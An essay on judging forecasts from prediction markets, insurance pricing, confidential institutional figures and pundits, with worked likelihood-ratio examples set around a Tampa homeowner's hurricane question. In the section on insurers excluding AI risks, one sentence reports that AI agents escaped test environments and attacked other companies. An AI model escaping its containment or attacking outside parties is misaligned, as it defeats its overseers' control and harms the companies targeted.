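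Crane and Strumpf also cite a 2026 paper by Diercks, Katz and Wright, who found that Kalshi's prices predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey of professional economists. Traders can look up published forecasts before they trade, so we would expect market prices to be at least that accurate. The market's main advantage here may be speed, because its price can move within minutes of news, while a survey has to wait for replies.

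### Traders with inside information

Insiders have the strongest combination of stake and knowledge. Fan and colleagues cite Mitts and Ofir, who describe reports that six new Polymarket accounts earned about $1.2 million in the hours before the strike on Iran, mostly on the February 28 contract. If the owners knew the strike was coming, their purchases pushed the price toward the truth, and someone who cared only about accuracy would have welcomed those purchases.

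There are still good reasons to object to these trades. The people on the other side were betting against someone who already knew the answer, and if this happens often enough, ordinary traders will leave and the market will lose their information. A soldier who bets on a secret operation may alert its target. An official who can influence the date of an event has a reason to choose the date she bet on, much like the founder whose forecast changed her company's prospects.

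People who read the price didn't gain much in return. One day before the strike, the February 28 contract had fallen to 7 cents. Across all the geopolitical questions they studied, Fan and colleagues found that, given the current price, recent purchases by new accounts, large accounts or accounts with a record of good timing didn't help predict whether an event would happen within three days.

An assistant can't tell an insider from a trader who is merely confident or who wants to move the price. In the fall of 2024, one trader with several accounts built up a reported $30 million bet on Trump on Polymarket. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that this was probably manipulation, then withdrew it two weeks later when the trader's identity and motive became known. If a price jumps and the assistant finds no news to explain it, it should tell the user both facts without guessing at the trader's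 motive.

### What to check before quoting a price

Before the assistant gives the homeowner in Tampa the 24-cent price for a major hurricane, it should look up how much money people have traded on that contract. The exchange's total volume doesn't show this, since about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026). Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 drew about $8,000 each. One of them, on whether weekly cases in Germany would pass a threshold, stood at 3% shortly before the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed it.

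High trading volume is weaker evidence of an accurate price than it seems. Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. The article's author runs a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in markets. But Clinton and Huang also found that busier markets were no more accurate after accounting for the type of question. The assistant should therefore use volume mainly to rule out prices that hardly anyone has traded on.

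The assistant should then read the contract's rules. In the market that Strijbis and his colleagues ran, violent action by China against Taiwan counted only if it killed at least 25 Taiwanese people. A hurricane contract might require a storm of Category 3 or higher at landfall. It would pay nothing for a storm that weakened to Category 2 just offshore, though that storm could still flood the homeowner's house. The rules also give the deadline, which has to match the period she is asking about. If the deadline is years away, the assistant should check whether the exchange pays interest and, if it doesn't, treat the price as a wide range of probabilities.

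The age of the price matters most when there is little trading. The 24 cents may come from a trade three days ago, while the best current offers are 15 cents from a buyer and 40 cents from a seller. In that case the assistant should give the range. If the last trade came before the weather agency's August revision and nobody has posted an offer since, the assistant should use the revision and leave the price out.

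## Insurers' prices and loss estimates

An insurer pays out more than it collects if it charges too little for a risk, and loses customers to rivals if it charges too much. Insurers therefore seem to have a stake in accuracy, although the two mistakes may not be equally harmful, since charging too little can put an insurer out of business. Demotech's *P/C Loss and Loss Adjustment Expense Reserve Studies* cites an investigation that identified inadequate pricing and deficient reserves as the leading cause of 35 Canadian insurers' failures between 1960 and 2005.

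### Working back from a premium

Suppose a homeowner pays $3,000 a year for $500,000 of cover. Her premium is 0.6% of the cover, but it pays for more than claims, so that percentage isn't the insurer's estimate of her expected loss. The invented figures below show how an insurer might build the price for her house and for a similar one on a hurricane coast.

| Part of the premium | Inland house | Coastal house |
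|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Expenses | $750 | $750 |
| Cost of capital | $300 | $1,500 |
| Extra charge for uncertainty | $150 | $450 |
| Total | $3,000 | $4,500 |

The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money an insurer has to hold for bad years. If the insurer holds $5,000 against the inland house and investors want 6%, that adds $300 to the price.

Insurers pay out about 60 cents of each premium dollar in claims, according to the trade site Insurance Thought Leadership. The expected loss on the inland house is therefore

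$3,000 × 0.6 / $500,000 = 0.36% of the cover a year

The same shortcut gives 0.54% for the coastal house, which is 50% higher than the insurer's real estimate. A hurricane would damage thousands of coastal houses at once, so the insurer holds $25,000 against each, and only 40% of the premium goes to claims. An assistant should look for the share of premiums paid out on that kind of cover over many years, since the share from a single quiet season would be far too low.

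An expected loss isn't a probability either. If a typical claim costs a tenth of the cover, an expected annual loss of 0.36% of the cover implies a 3.6% chance of a claim each year. Neither number is the chance that a major hurricane hits Florida, because most of those storms would miss any given street.

### The five-year hurricane forecasts

Insurers often lease their hurricane estimates from specialist firms. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) reports that one of these firms, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), charged large insurers $1 million a year or more. Such firms had long based their estimates on a century or more of storms. In October 2005, about six weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS gathered four scientists in Bermuda and asked them how many hurricanes would form and reach land over the next five years. Their estimates differed, but all were above the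 historical average. RMS averaged them, which raised the expected number of major hurricanes striking the United States from 0.63 a year to 0.90.

This and related changes raised expected losses by about 40% nationwide in the model RMS released in 2006, according to Clark (2009). A.M. Best, a company that rates insurers' finances, had already adopted the forecast for its stress test, and St. John reports that the industry needed another $82 billion to pass. State Farm raised its Florida rates by 47%. Two rival modelers, AIR and EQECAT, also issued five-year forecasts.

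Insured hurricane losses from 2006 to 2010 totaled $15.2 billion. Losses at the long-term average would have been about $50 billion, and the three firms' forecasts implied $60 billion to $68 billion, according to Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*. Karen Clark, whose consultancy did the comparison, had run AIR when it issued its forecast, so she was also criticizing her own former company.

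The gap in dollars looks more damning than it is, because a few storms cause most of the damage. Pielke (2009), in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages*, puts average damage at $11.3 billion a year but the median at only $1.2 billion, so cheap years are normal. Counting storms is a fairer test. The long-term average is 1.7 landfalls a year, or 8.5 in five years, while St. John reports that the RMS model called for at least 11. Four hurricanes came ashore, none of them in Florida. If hurricanes arrive independently at a steady rate, the likelihood ratio in favor of the long-term average is

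(8.5 / 11)⁴ × e^(11 − 8.5) ≈ 4.3

Someone who had been 80% confident in the RMS rate, with the long-term average as the only alternative, should have dropped to 48%. That is a large drop, but it doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable. An RMS researcher had made a similar point after two quiet seasons, in a reply that Pielke posted as *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (2007). Pielke argues that telling skill from luck in such forecasts would take decades. If he is right, insurers in 2006 had no good evidence that the new forecast was better than the old average, but they raised prices because of it.

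RMS didn't pay the claims, so it had much less of a stake in accuracy than its customers did. In *82 billion prediction* (2010), Pielke saw the appearance of a conflict of interest, because clients benefited from forecasts above the historical average. Consumer groups accused the firm of colluding with insurers. RMS replied that its model reflected "widespread agreement among researchers", according to Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007).

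Insurers' response to a lower forecast is better evidence of bias. In 2008 RMS lowered its forecast of major landfalls from 0.9 a year to 0.8, which undid more than a third of the original increase. A broker told St. John that many in the industry ignored the reduction, although they had quickly adopted the forecast when it raised their loss estimates.

RMS's forecasts weren't always high, though. For 2017 to 2021, RMS (2017) forecast 6% fewer major hurricane landfalls than the long-term rate, just before one of the costliest seasons on record. RMS kept the forecast after that season, and its *Impact of the 2017 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2018) warned that revising it after one potentially anomalous season might be shortsighted. By then the firm was weighting 13 climate models by how well each predicted past periods, instead of averaging scientists' guesses.

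Five-year forecasts may also have improved. Using predictions made in November 2019, the British Met Office estimated a more than 95% chance that insured US hurricane losses would be above average from 2020 to 2024. GOOS's *Impressive accuracy in multi-year Met Office hurricane predictions* judged that forecast a success, but it covers only one five-year period.

Competition was a weak check on overcharging in 2006 because many insurers used the same model, and an insurer that trusted the old average still had to satisfy A.M. Best. An assistant that found ten Florida insurers charging similar prices would have had something closer to one estimate than ten. Florida's state catastrophe fund tries to limit this problem by blending several models, giving the most weight to those whose results are closest together, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011).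 This protects the fund from a single outlying model but not from a mistake that most modelers share.

### Long-term care insurance

Insurers' estimates were too high in the hurricane case, but they can also be too low. American insurers made that mistake with long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and help at home in old age.

Customers typically buy this cover decades before they need it. Those who stop paying usually lose the cover, and their past premiums help pay other people's claims. Insurers therefore had to guess how many customers would quit, and they used moderate rates from health insurance. When pricing new policies, they still assumed that 2.8% would quit each year in 2000 but only 0.7% by 2014, according to Broker World's *Reflecting On Rates*, which calls overestimating how many would quit one of the biggest causes of the underpricing.

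The difference compounds. Ignoring deaths, the share of customers who still have their policies after 25 years is

0.972²⁵ = 49% at the old rate, and 0.993²⁵ = 84% at the new one

So an insurer that priced for the old rate could face about 70% more claims than planned. Interest rates were also lower than insurers had assumed, so they had less investment income to pay those claims.

Long-term care insurers had plenty of money at risk, but the results came too late for them to correct their prices. The average buyer is 57, and pricing a policy takes assumptions for more than 50 years ahead, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Understanding Premium Rate Increases on Private Long-Term Care Insurance Policyholders*. Many of the people who set the original prices had probably retired before anyone knew how wrong those prices were. Jesse Slome, who runs the industry's trade association,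 told Hilton in *Birth of LTCi* that the assumptions were reasonable when insurers made them. He may be right, but the resulting prices were still badly wrong.

Insurers could also pass on some of the cost of their mistakes. Genworth's *LTC Insurance Premium Increases* explains that an insurer may raise premiums on existing policies if its assumptions turn out wrong. ThinkAdvisor's *Many LTCI Companies Leave Antiselection Out of Rate Hike Analyses* (2019) describes a survey of 23 insurers and reinsurers in which 70% of the issuers counted on future increases when testing whether their reserves were adequate. Only 27% allowed for the likelihood that healthier customers would leave after an increase. An assistant should give a price less weight as an estimate if the seller can change it later.

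### Reserves for past claims

Researchers can check insurers' reserves more systematically. A reserve is the money an insurer sets aside for claims it hasn't finished paying on events that have already happened. Years later, the actual payments show whether the reserve was too high or too low.

Insurers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their loss estimates, which determine how much they set aside in reserve. A larger reserve lowers this year's taxable profit and can help persuade a regulator to allow higher prices, while a smaller one makes a struggling insurer look healthier. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, tested these motives together and found that insurers raised reserves for tax purposes and to soften the effect of regulators holding prices down. Financially weak insurers underestimated their reserves more than other insurers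 did.

Grace and Leverty's evidence casts doubt on the idea that weak insurers report low reserves to hide their condition from solvency regulators. These insurers may have made honest mistakes, since an insurer that underestimates its claims is likely to charge too little and become weak. Grace and Leverty also found that many earlier conclusions depended on how researchers had defined a reserve error. So an assistant can't assume that a low reserve is deceptive just because the insurer is in trouble.

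Eastman (2017), in *Three Essays on Insurer Loss Reserve Errors*, found that insurers whose financial rating was below their target shaded their reserves downward, which raises reported income, while those at or above their target did not. He also found shading related to executives' pay, but only in insurers owned by shareholders.

Even an honest reserve may not be a best guess. Some long-term care insurers add a "provision for adverse deviation", a margin in case things go badly (covered in Milliman's *Long-Term Care Insurance Valuation*, 2012). Insurers also tend to judge their reserves by looking at other insurers', according to Chen and Connell (2012). Several companies can therefore make the same mistake at once.

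### What else moves a price

If a regulator holds the coastal homeowner's premium at $3,000 when the insurer wants $4,500, the price reflects the regulator's decision as much as the insurer's estimate. Lockwood (2023) notes that legislation also prevents large price swings from one year to the next, so an insurer that revises its estimate of hurricane losses may need several years to adjust its prices.

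A home insurer usually sells one year of cover at a time. It can profitably insure a house this year even if it expects the sea to reach the house by 2050, because it can raise the price or stop offering cover before then. A low premium is therefore not evidence against long-term climate risk.

Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. When reinsurers charge more after a disaster has depleted their capital, homeowners' premiums may rise even if storms are no more likely than before.

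A low price may come from an insurer that couldn't pay its claims. As State Farm and Allstate retreated from Florida, small companies with a few million dollars took on billions of dollars' worth of property, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John*. Suppose one of them has $5 million and faces a 2% chance each year of a storm that causes $100 million in claims. Its expected claims are $2 million a year. But its owners can lose only their $5 million and that year's premiums, so they could collect $1 million in premiums, half the expected claims, and still make money on average.

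### Why insurers refuse to cover AI

Insurers usually charge more for a high risk rather than refuse to cover it, as they do with teenage drivers. They are more likely to refuse when they can't estimate a risk, or when many customers could suffer losses at the same time.

Suppose 10,000 companies each want $100,000 of cover against errors by their AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in a given year. If the errors are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $14 million. If every company uses the same system, and it has a 1% chance of failing for all of them at once, the expected cost is still $10 million a year. But a failure would cost $1 billion, so an insurer with $50 million of capital can't sell that cover.

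*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line, which could pass an entire defective batch and lead to thousands of claims. Insurers have little history from which to price such losses. Many older policies covered AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI, much as policies twenty years ago covered hacking losses that insurers had never priced. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising out of generative AI.

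Several large insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims related to generative AI were likely to increase, but it also said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Its filing gave it the option to exclude those risks later. By September 2026 the standard exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes's (2026) *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, though most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI.

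The reasons people in the industry give mostly point to uncertainty. An executive at the insurer Mosaic called AI "too much of a black box". In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" and said the industry needed to understand how the risks add up. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so Doyle has a reason to play down the danger. Insurers also have grounds for concern, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies.

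If a user asks whether AI is too dangerous for her business, the assistant should treat insurers' AI exclusions as evidence that losses could be large and are hard to predict. The exclusions are much weaker evidence of how likely her own business is to suffer a loss. The assistant should interpret refusals to insure differently where regulators cap prices, since an insurer that leaves Florida because it can't charge enough may well think the risk is high.

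### Which insurer figures to trust

Records of claims insurers have paid deserve the most weight, because they show what happened rather than what anyone expected. However, they cover only people who bought insurance and the losses their policies included. A price that customers pay also deserves extra weight if the insurer could set it freely, has enough capital to honor it, and will learn fairly soon whether it was right. Car insurance usually meets these conditions much better than long-term care insurance.

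Rate filings deserve less trust, because an insurer that wants a higher price has a reason to present the risk as high. An assistant can treat a filing like the house seller's description of her roof, and give it more weight when the insurer admits that the risk has fallen. Insurers' public reports and lobbying papers deserve no extra weight just because the company has money at stake, since errors in them don't usually lead it to pay more in claims.

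The 30% hurricane estimate in the Tampa example came from a rate filing. Before giving it more weight than the weather agency's 20%, the assistant should find out what the insurer eventually charged and who supplied its hurricane model. If the assistant can't find out, it should start from the agency's figure and adjust it only slightly upward because of the filing.

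## Internal figures of regulators and companies

An internal figure is an estimate or dataset that an organization makes for its own decisions and not for publication. The insurer that filed for a higher rate in Tampa, for example, probably has another hurricane estimate, which it uses to decide how many coastal houses to cover. Exaggerating the risk in its filing may get it a higher price, but exaggerating it in the internal estimate would lead it to turn away profitable customers. The argument for trusting internal figures is that people have a reason to shape the numbers they publish but need accurate ones for their own decisions.

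The organization may also know more than outsiders do. The insurer has claims records for every street it covers, so its internal estimate could be more accurate than a columnist's guess even if nobody had a motive to mislead. An assistant needs to separate the effect of better records from the effect of incentives. If the insurer's only advantage is its records, its public statements should be as good as its private ones, but if incentives matter, its public statements may mislead however much it knows. The best evidence comes from cases where the same organization reported the same facts to two audiences.

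### The same drug trials in two places

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must register its supporting trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), say in advance how it will measure success, and hand over the raw data. It has much more freedom when it writes up the same trials for medical journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA and journal records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

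The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, or 51%. A doctor who relied on journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, appeared positive. The counts also show how much a reader could have learned from each kind of report:

| What the reader finds | Trials the FDA judged positive | Other trials | Likelihood ratio for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article reporting a positive result | 37 | 11 | 3.2 |
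| Article reporting no clear benefit | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No article | 1 | 22 | 0.04 |

A missing article was stronger evidence than a favorable one. A reader who began with a 51% estimate that a trial's result was positive should have raised it to 77% after finding a positive article, and lowered it to 4% after learning that the company had run the trial and no article had appeared. But the reader needed a list of the trials to know that an article was missing.

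The average benefit over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. The published trials averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data, so roughly 0.06 of the gap came from leaving out unpublished trials and 0.04 from how the articles presented the published ones. In 11 articles, the authors highlighted a favorable result instead of the outcome they had planned to test, and nine of those articles left out the planned outcome entirely. Every drug still beat the placebo when Turner and his colleagues pooled its trials.

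The companies supplied the data for both records, so they knew no more when they wrote to the FDA than when they wrote for journals. FDA reviewers also don't earn a bonus for being right. The FDA's record was better mainly because the agency had each company's plan in advance and could check the results against it. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* notes that this leaves less room for manipulating the analysis. The comparison is therefore better evidence for compulsory disclosure than for trusting an organization's internal files. It also doesn't show that companies were responsible for the whole gap between the records, because journals may have rejected some papers with disappointing results.

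Journals began to require advance registration in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials publicly. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported 47% of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, up from 11% for the older drugs. All 15 positive trials appeared as positive, but so did two of the other 15, so the likelihood ratio for a favorable article rose from 3.2 to 7.5. The sample is small, and lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped as much as the rules did. But companies' articles became more reliable even though the companies wanted to sell drugs as much as ever.

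### The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts

Before each meeting of the committee that sets American interest rates, the staff of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, prepare a forecast of inflation and growth. The Fed keeps it confidential for about five years. Romer and Romer (1996), in *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*, tested whether private forecasters could have improved their inflation forecasts by seeing the staff's. They estimated b in the formula

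actual inflation − private forecast = a + b × (staff forecast − private forecast)

The weight on the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecast, b, would be 0 if that forecast added nothing to the private one, and 1 if a reader with both should ignore the private one. For forecasts beyond the current quarter, b was typically between 1 and 1.5, so when private forecasters expected 5% and the staff expected 4%, inflation averaged 4% or a little less. The journal version, *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000), reached the same conclusion.

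Better incentives don't easily explain this result, because private forecasters sell their forecasts and so also have a strong financial reason to be accurate. Romer and Romer credited the Fed's resources, which far exceeded those of the largest private forecaster. They doubted that the staff did better by knowing what the committee was planning, because interest rates take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, and the staff's forecasts were already more accurate one or two quarters ahead. Also, if the staff had predicted high inflation because they knew of coming rate cuts, cuts should have followed those predictions. The committee tended to raise rates instead, although the evidence for this was weaker.

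*Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2007) found that from 1992 to 2001 the Fed staff's lead in forecasting survived only for inflation, and only over a very short horizon. The Fed still had its large staff, so staff size can't fully explain the earlier lead. D'Agostino and Whelan suggest that the Fed lost an insider's advantage when it became more open about its goals and, from 1994, began announcing its decisions. Whelan had worked on the Fed's inflation forecasts, so he had little reason to play down their quality.

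In *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García compared 318 Fed staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with the consensus of private forecasters. The average squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the consensus. Averaging the two forecasts reduced it only to 1.54, which implies a correlation of about 0.92 between their errors. An assistant with both would have had little more than one independent forecast.

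### What policymakers publish

The committee's members publish their own forecasts four times a year, after seeing the staff's. If publishing a forecast tempts people to shape it, the members' forecasts should be worse than the staff's. Romer and Romer reported in 2008 that policymakers' attempts to improve on the staff forecasts were counterproductive, though Christina Romer called that work "our first pass at this topic" in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had improved on the staff forecasts in more recent years, particularly when the economy was weak or uncertain.

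Brookings' *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast* compared 142 pairs of forecasts from 2007 to 2017. The policymakers' published median forecast for inflation was above the staff's in 75% of cases and below it in 1%, yet the two were almost equally accurate. In December 2015, for example, policymakers predicted inflation of 1.6% for the following year and the staff predicted 1.2%. Actual inflation was 1.7%.

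Fed policymakers' inflation forecasts could lean toward the 2% target because policymakers want the public to believe that inflation will return to it. But the lean could also arise without any wish to persuade, because each member's forecast assumes that the committee will set the interest rates that member thinks best. An assistant that assumed a motive and lowered the 2015 forecast would have made it less accurate.

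The San Francisco Fed's *Examining the Performance of FOMC Inflation Forecasts* (2024) identified a more useful correction by finding that policymakers adjusted their forecasts too slowly. After they raised a forecast, inflation tended to exceed even the new figure. Private economists' forecasts show the same pattern, so it probably has little to do with the pressures of public office. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) found that households, private forecasters and policymakers all made large errors during the pandemic and its aftermath.

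### Bank supervisors against investors

Bank supervisors can inspect loan files that investors never see, and they give each bank a confidential rating. In *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) tested how well these assessments predicted changes in the performance of large American banking companies. The supervisors were generally less accurate than the stock and bond markets, except when they had recently inspected the bank in person.

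That exception suggests that inside information helps only while it is fresh. *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?* points out that a bank's condition can worsen quickly between inspections, but investors can revise a share price every day.

Berger and his colleagues think differing incentives explain part of the result. Shareholders profit by anticipating a bank's future earnings, while supervisors probably care most about whether it will fail. If so, supervisors' ratings might do better on a test of predicting failures. Supervisors and bond rating agencies also each had some information that would have helped the other, so the less accurate source was still worth consulting.

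### Exxon's climate projections

In 1982 the oil company Exxon sent its managers a briefing, marked as proprietary, that included a graph of projected global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes) compared 16 projections that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Ten of the 16, or 63%, matched the observed warming within their margins of error. Some graphs and tables contained several scenarios, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, the share was 83%.

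They also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means perfect agreement and 0% means no better than predicting no warming. The average was 67% for all 16 projections and 72% for those from the company's own models. A second method, which allowed for errors in predicting greenhouse gas levels, gave 67% and 75%. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government researchers.

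In public, the company's executives questioned whether anyone could make such projections. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not "a sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". This contrast is strong evidence that a company's public statements can be much less accurate than what it knows internally. It isn't evidence that the company knew more than outsiders, and an assistant could have learned as much from government scientists.

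Some of the good projections were public. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed publications, and the other seven were internal memos. One of the publications, from 1985, contained the projection with the highest skill score, 99%. The company's scientists seem to have been accurate both in private and in their published work. An assistant can use this pattern without leaked memos, by comparing what a company's researchers publish in technical journals with what its executives tell the public.

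Two of the three authors have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But the documents and temperature records are public, so other researchers can check the comparison.

### Official optimism and pressure from above

Governments base their budgets on their own economic forecasts, but those forecasts tend to be too optimistic. In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2011) studied official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, especially during booms and three years ahead. The bias was even larger in euro countries, whose rules limit budget deficits.

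Government growth forecasts are a serious problem for the idea that people get a number right when they have to act on it. A finance minister who forecasts strong growth can raise spending now and still project a deficit within the limit. The shortfall comes later, perhaps under another minister. Frankel found that Chile largely avoided this optimistic bias after it gave independent experts responsibility for the key estimates.

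Forecasters who don't write the budget may have less reason to skew their forecasts. *Fiscal Forecasts at the FOMC* found limited evidence of bias in the Fed staff's budget forecasts, which also contained useful information that was missing from those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecaster. But a gap between two official forecasts doesn't show which is biased. In 2025 the CBO's economic outlook was more pessimistic than the White House budget office's, according to American Action Forum's *How CBO’s Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*. The CBO was also more pessimistic than the Fed, so its gap with the White House may not reflect White House optimism.

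Companies can mislead themselves in a similar way. Suppose an engineer estimates that a bridge will cost $100 million. Three managers who want the project to go ahead each cut the estimate by 10% before passing it up, so the chief executive sees about $73 million. She has good reason to want the true cost, because her company will pay it, but the people who prepared her figure had reasons to please her. An assistant weighing an internal figure should therefore ask what happens to the person who prepared it if it is bad news, as well as what the organization stands to lose.

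### How internal figures reach an assistant

An assistant sees an internal figure only after someone has released it, and how it was released affects what it can show. The Fed releases its staff forecasts as a complete series, so nobody can pick out the successes, but only after five years. For current forecasts, the assistant has to rely on the few staff numbers that appear in meeting minutes. The FDA reviews that Turner and his colleagues used covered only approved drugs, so they can't show how companies reported trials of drugs that were not approved. For eight of the older drugs, the researchers needed paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information requests.

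Leaked memos and court documents are selected too. People usually publish a leaked memo because it is embarrassing, and lawyers quote the pages that help their client. Supran and his colleagues analyzed every internal Exxon document on global warming that they knew to be public, but they couldn't know whether the company's unreleased files contained worse projections. Some of the documents came from an archive that Exxon itself had provided, so it is less likely that the company's critics chose them all.

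Selective publication can make a favorable study much weaker evidence. Suppose a company's internal studies come out favorable 80% of the time if its product works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the company commits in advance to publishing one study, a favorable result has a likelihood ratio of 16. If it instead runs 20 studies and releases only the best without disclosing the others, it will get at least one favorable result 64% of the time even if the product doesn't work. The ratio falls to about 1.6, even though the released study may be accurate.

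Before relying on an internal figure, an assistant should find out who released it and whether they could have released a different one. A complete series deserves much more weight than a single page. The assistant should also check what the figure was for. A leaked slide that shows unemployment at 10% might come from a test of whether banks could survive a recession rather than from a forecast. If the figure is old, such as a bank rating from before the last inspection, a current public source may well be better.

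### Claims about data that nobody can see

Companies often say that their internal data supports a claim without releasing the data. Turner and his colleagues found an example among the newer antidepressants. A review article by employees of a drug's maker cited an unpublished trial as "data on file". Readers could not tell from that phrase that the FDA had judged the trial negative.

An assistant should treat such a claim as a statement by the company, made with the company's motives, and not give it the extra weight that the data might deserve. The same applies to the seller of the house in Tampa, whose word "safe" had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, if she says that her inspector found the roof safe but doesn't show the report.

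Her word is even weaker evidence if she could easily have shown the report. Suppose sellers with a favorable report hand it over 80% of the time, and sellers with an unfavorable one never do. A seller who says "safe" and shows nothing is then withholding either a favorable report or an unfavorable one. If the roof is safe, the chance of hearing "safe" without seeing the report is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.47. The ratio is about 0.5, so a family that started with a 50% chance that the roof is safe should lower it to 33%. Her failure to show the report can push the ratio below 1, which her motive alone could never do.

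An assistant should count a speaker's failure to show her data against her only if she is free to show it. Medical records contain private information, and a bank generally can't publish its supervisors' confidential rating. In such cases, the assistant should look for someone else who has seen the data and has no stake in the conclusion, such as an independent auditor.

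## Commentators, analysts and sponsored experts

Under the proposal, an assistant would trust commentators least, but they don't all face the same pressures. A television pundit needs viewers, while a stock analyst works for a brokerage that earns money when people buy shares. If an assistant discounted their claims equally, it would often correct in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount.

### Pundits

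Philip Tetlock spent two decades tracking about 82,000 predictions by 284 experts, according to Marquette University Law School. In *Expert Political judgment*, Collins explains that each expert divided 10 points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing. Doctorates, policy experience and access to classified information made almost no difference. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins points out that a simple rule that predicted the recent past would continue beat the experts.

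More famous experts were less accurate. In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Experts may start to exaggerate once they get attention, or producers may pick the ones who already do. The famous experts could not win viewers by exaggerating to Tetlock, so they probably believed much of what they told him.

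The worst results came from experts who regularly predicted booms or disasters. *The problem with punditry* reports that the optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios an average probability of 65%, but only 15% came true. The pessimists gave bleak ones 70%, and 12% came true. If each group had given its average probability every time, the Brier scores (lower is better) would have been about 0.38 for the optimists and 0.44 for the pessimists, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Tetlock singled out these groups as the most reliable exaggerators, so the figures don't describe pundits in general.

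He also divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and admit doubt. Foxes made fewer mistakes, but hedgehogs "pile up more hits on Google". An assistant that searches the web may therefore find far more hedgehogs than foxes in its results, before it weights any source. It can partly compensate by looking for writers who concede points to the other side, whatever their popularity.

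### Economic forecasters

Business economists often have to win publicity for their employers as well as produce accurate forecasts. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum model a forecaster whose pay falls with the square of her error but rises if she attracts publicity by naming the correct figure. She shares that publicity with everyone else who named the same figure.

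Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth next year has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. They care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who forecast correctly. If they all forecast 2%, each expects 0.4% of the publicity. A forecaster who switches to 4% expects 10%, because she would get all of it if growth were 4%. Others will then switch too, until 40 forecast 2%, 20 each forecast 1% and 3%, and 10 each forecast 0% and 4%. Each then expects 1% of the publicity, and nobody gains by switching.

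A reader would see disagreement among forecasters who all believe the same thing. Their average forecast would still be 2%, so an assistant could use that and ignore the disagreement. If employers also penalize errors, forecasters stay closer to the middle.

Laster and his colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth published from 1976 to 1995. Industrial companies mainly use forecasts for their own planning, and their forecasters were on average 0.37 percentage points from the consensus. Independent forecasters, who have their own names to advertise, were 0.82 points away. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Four firms beat it in the first half of the period, but none of them did in the second.

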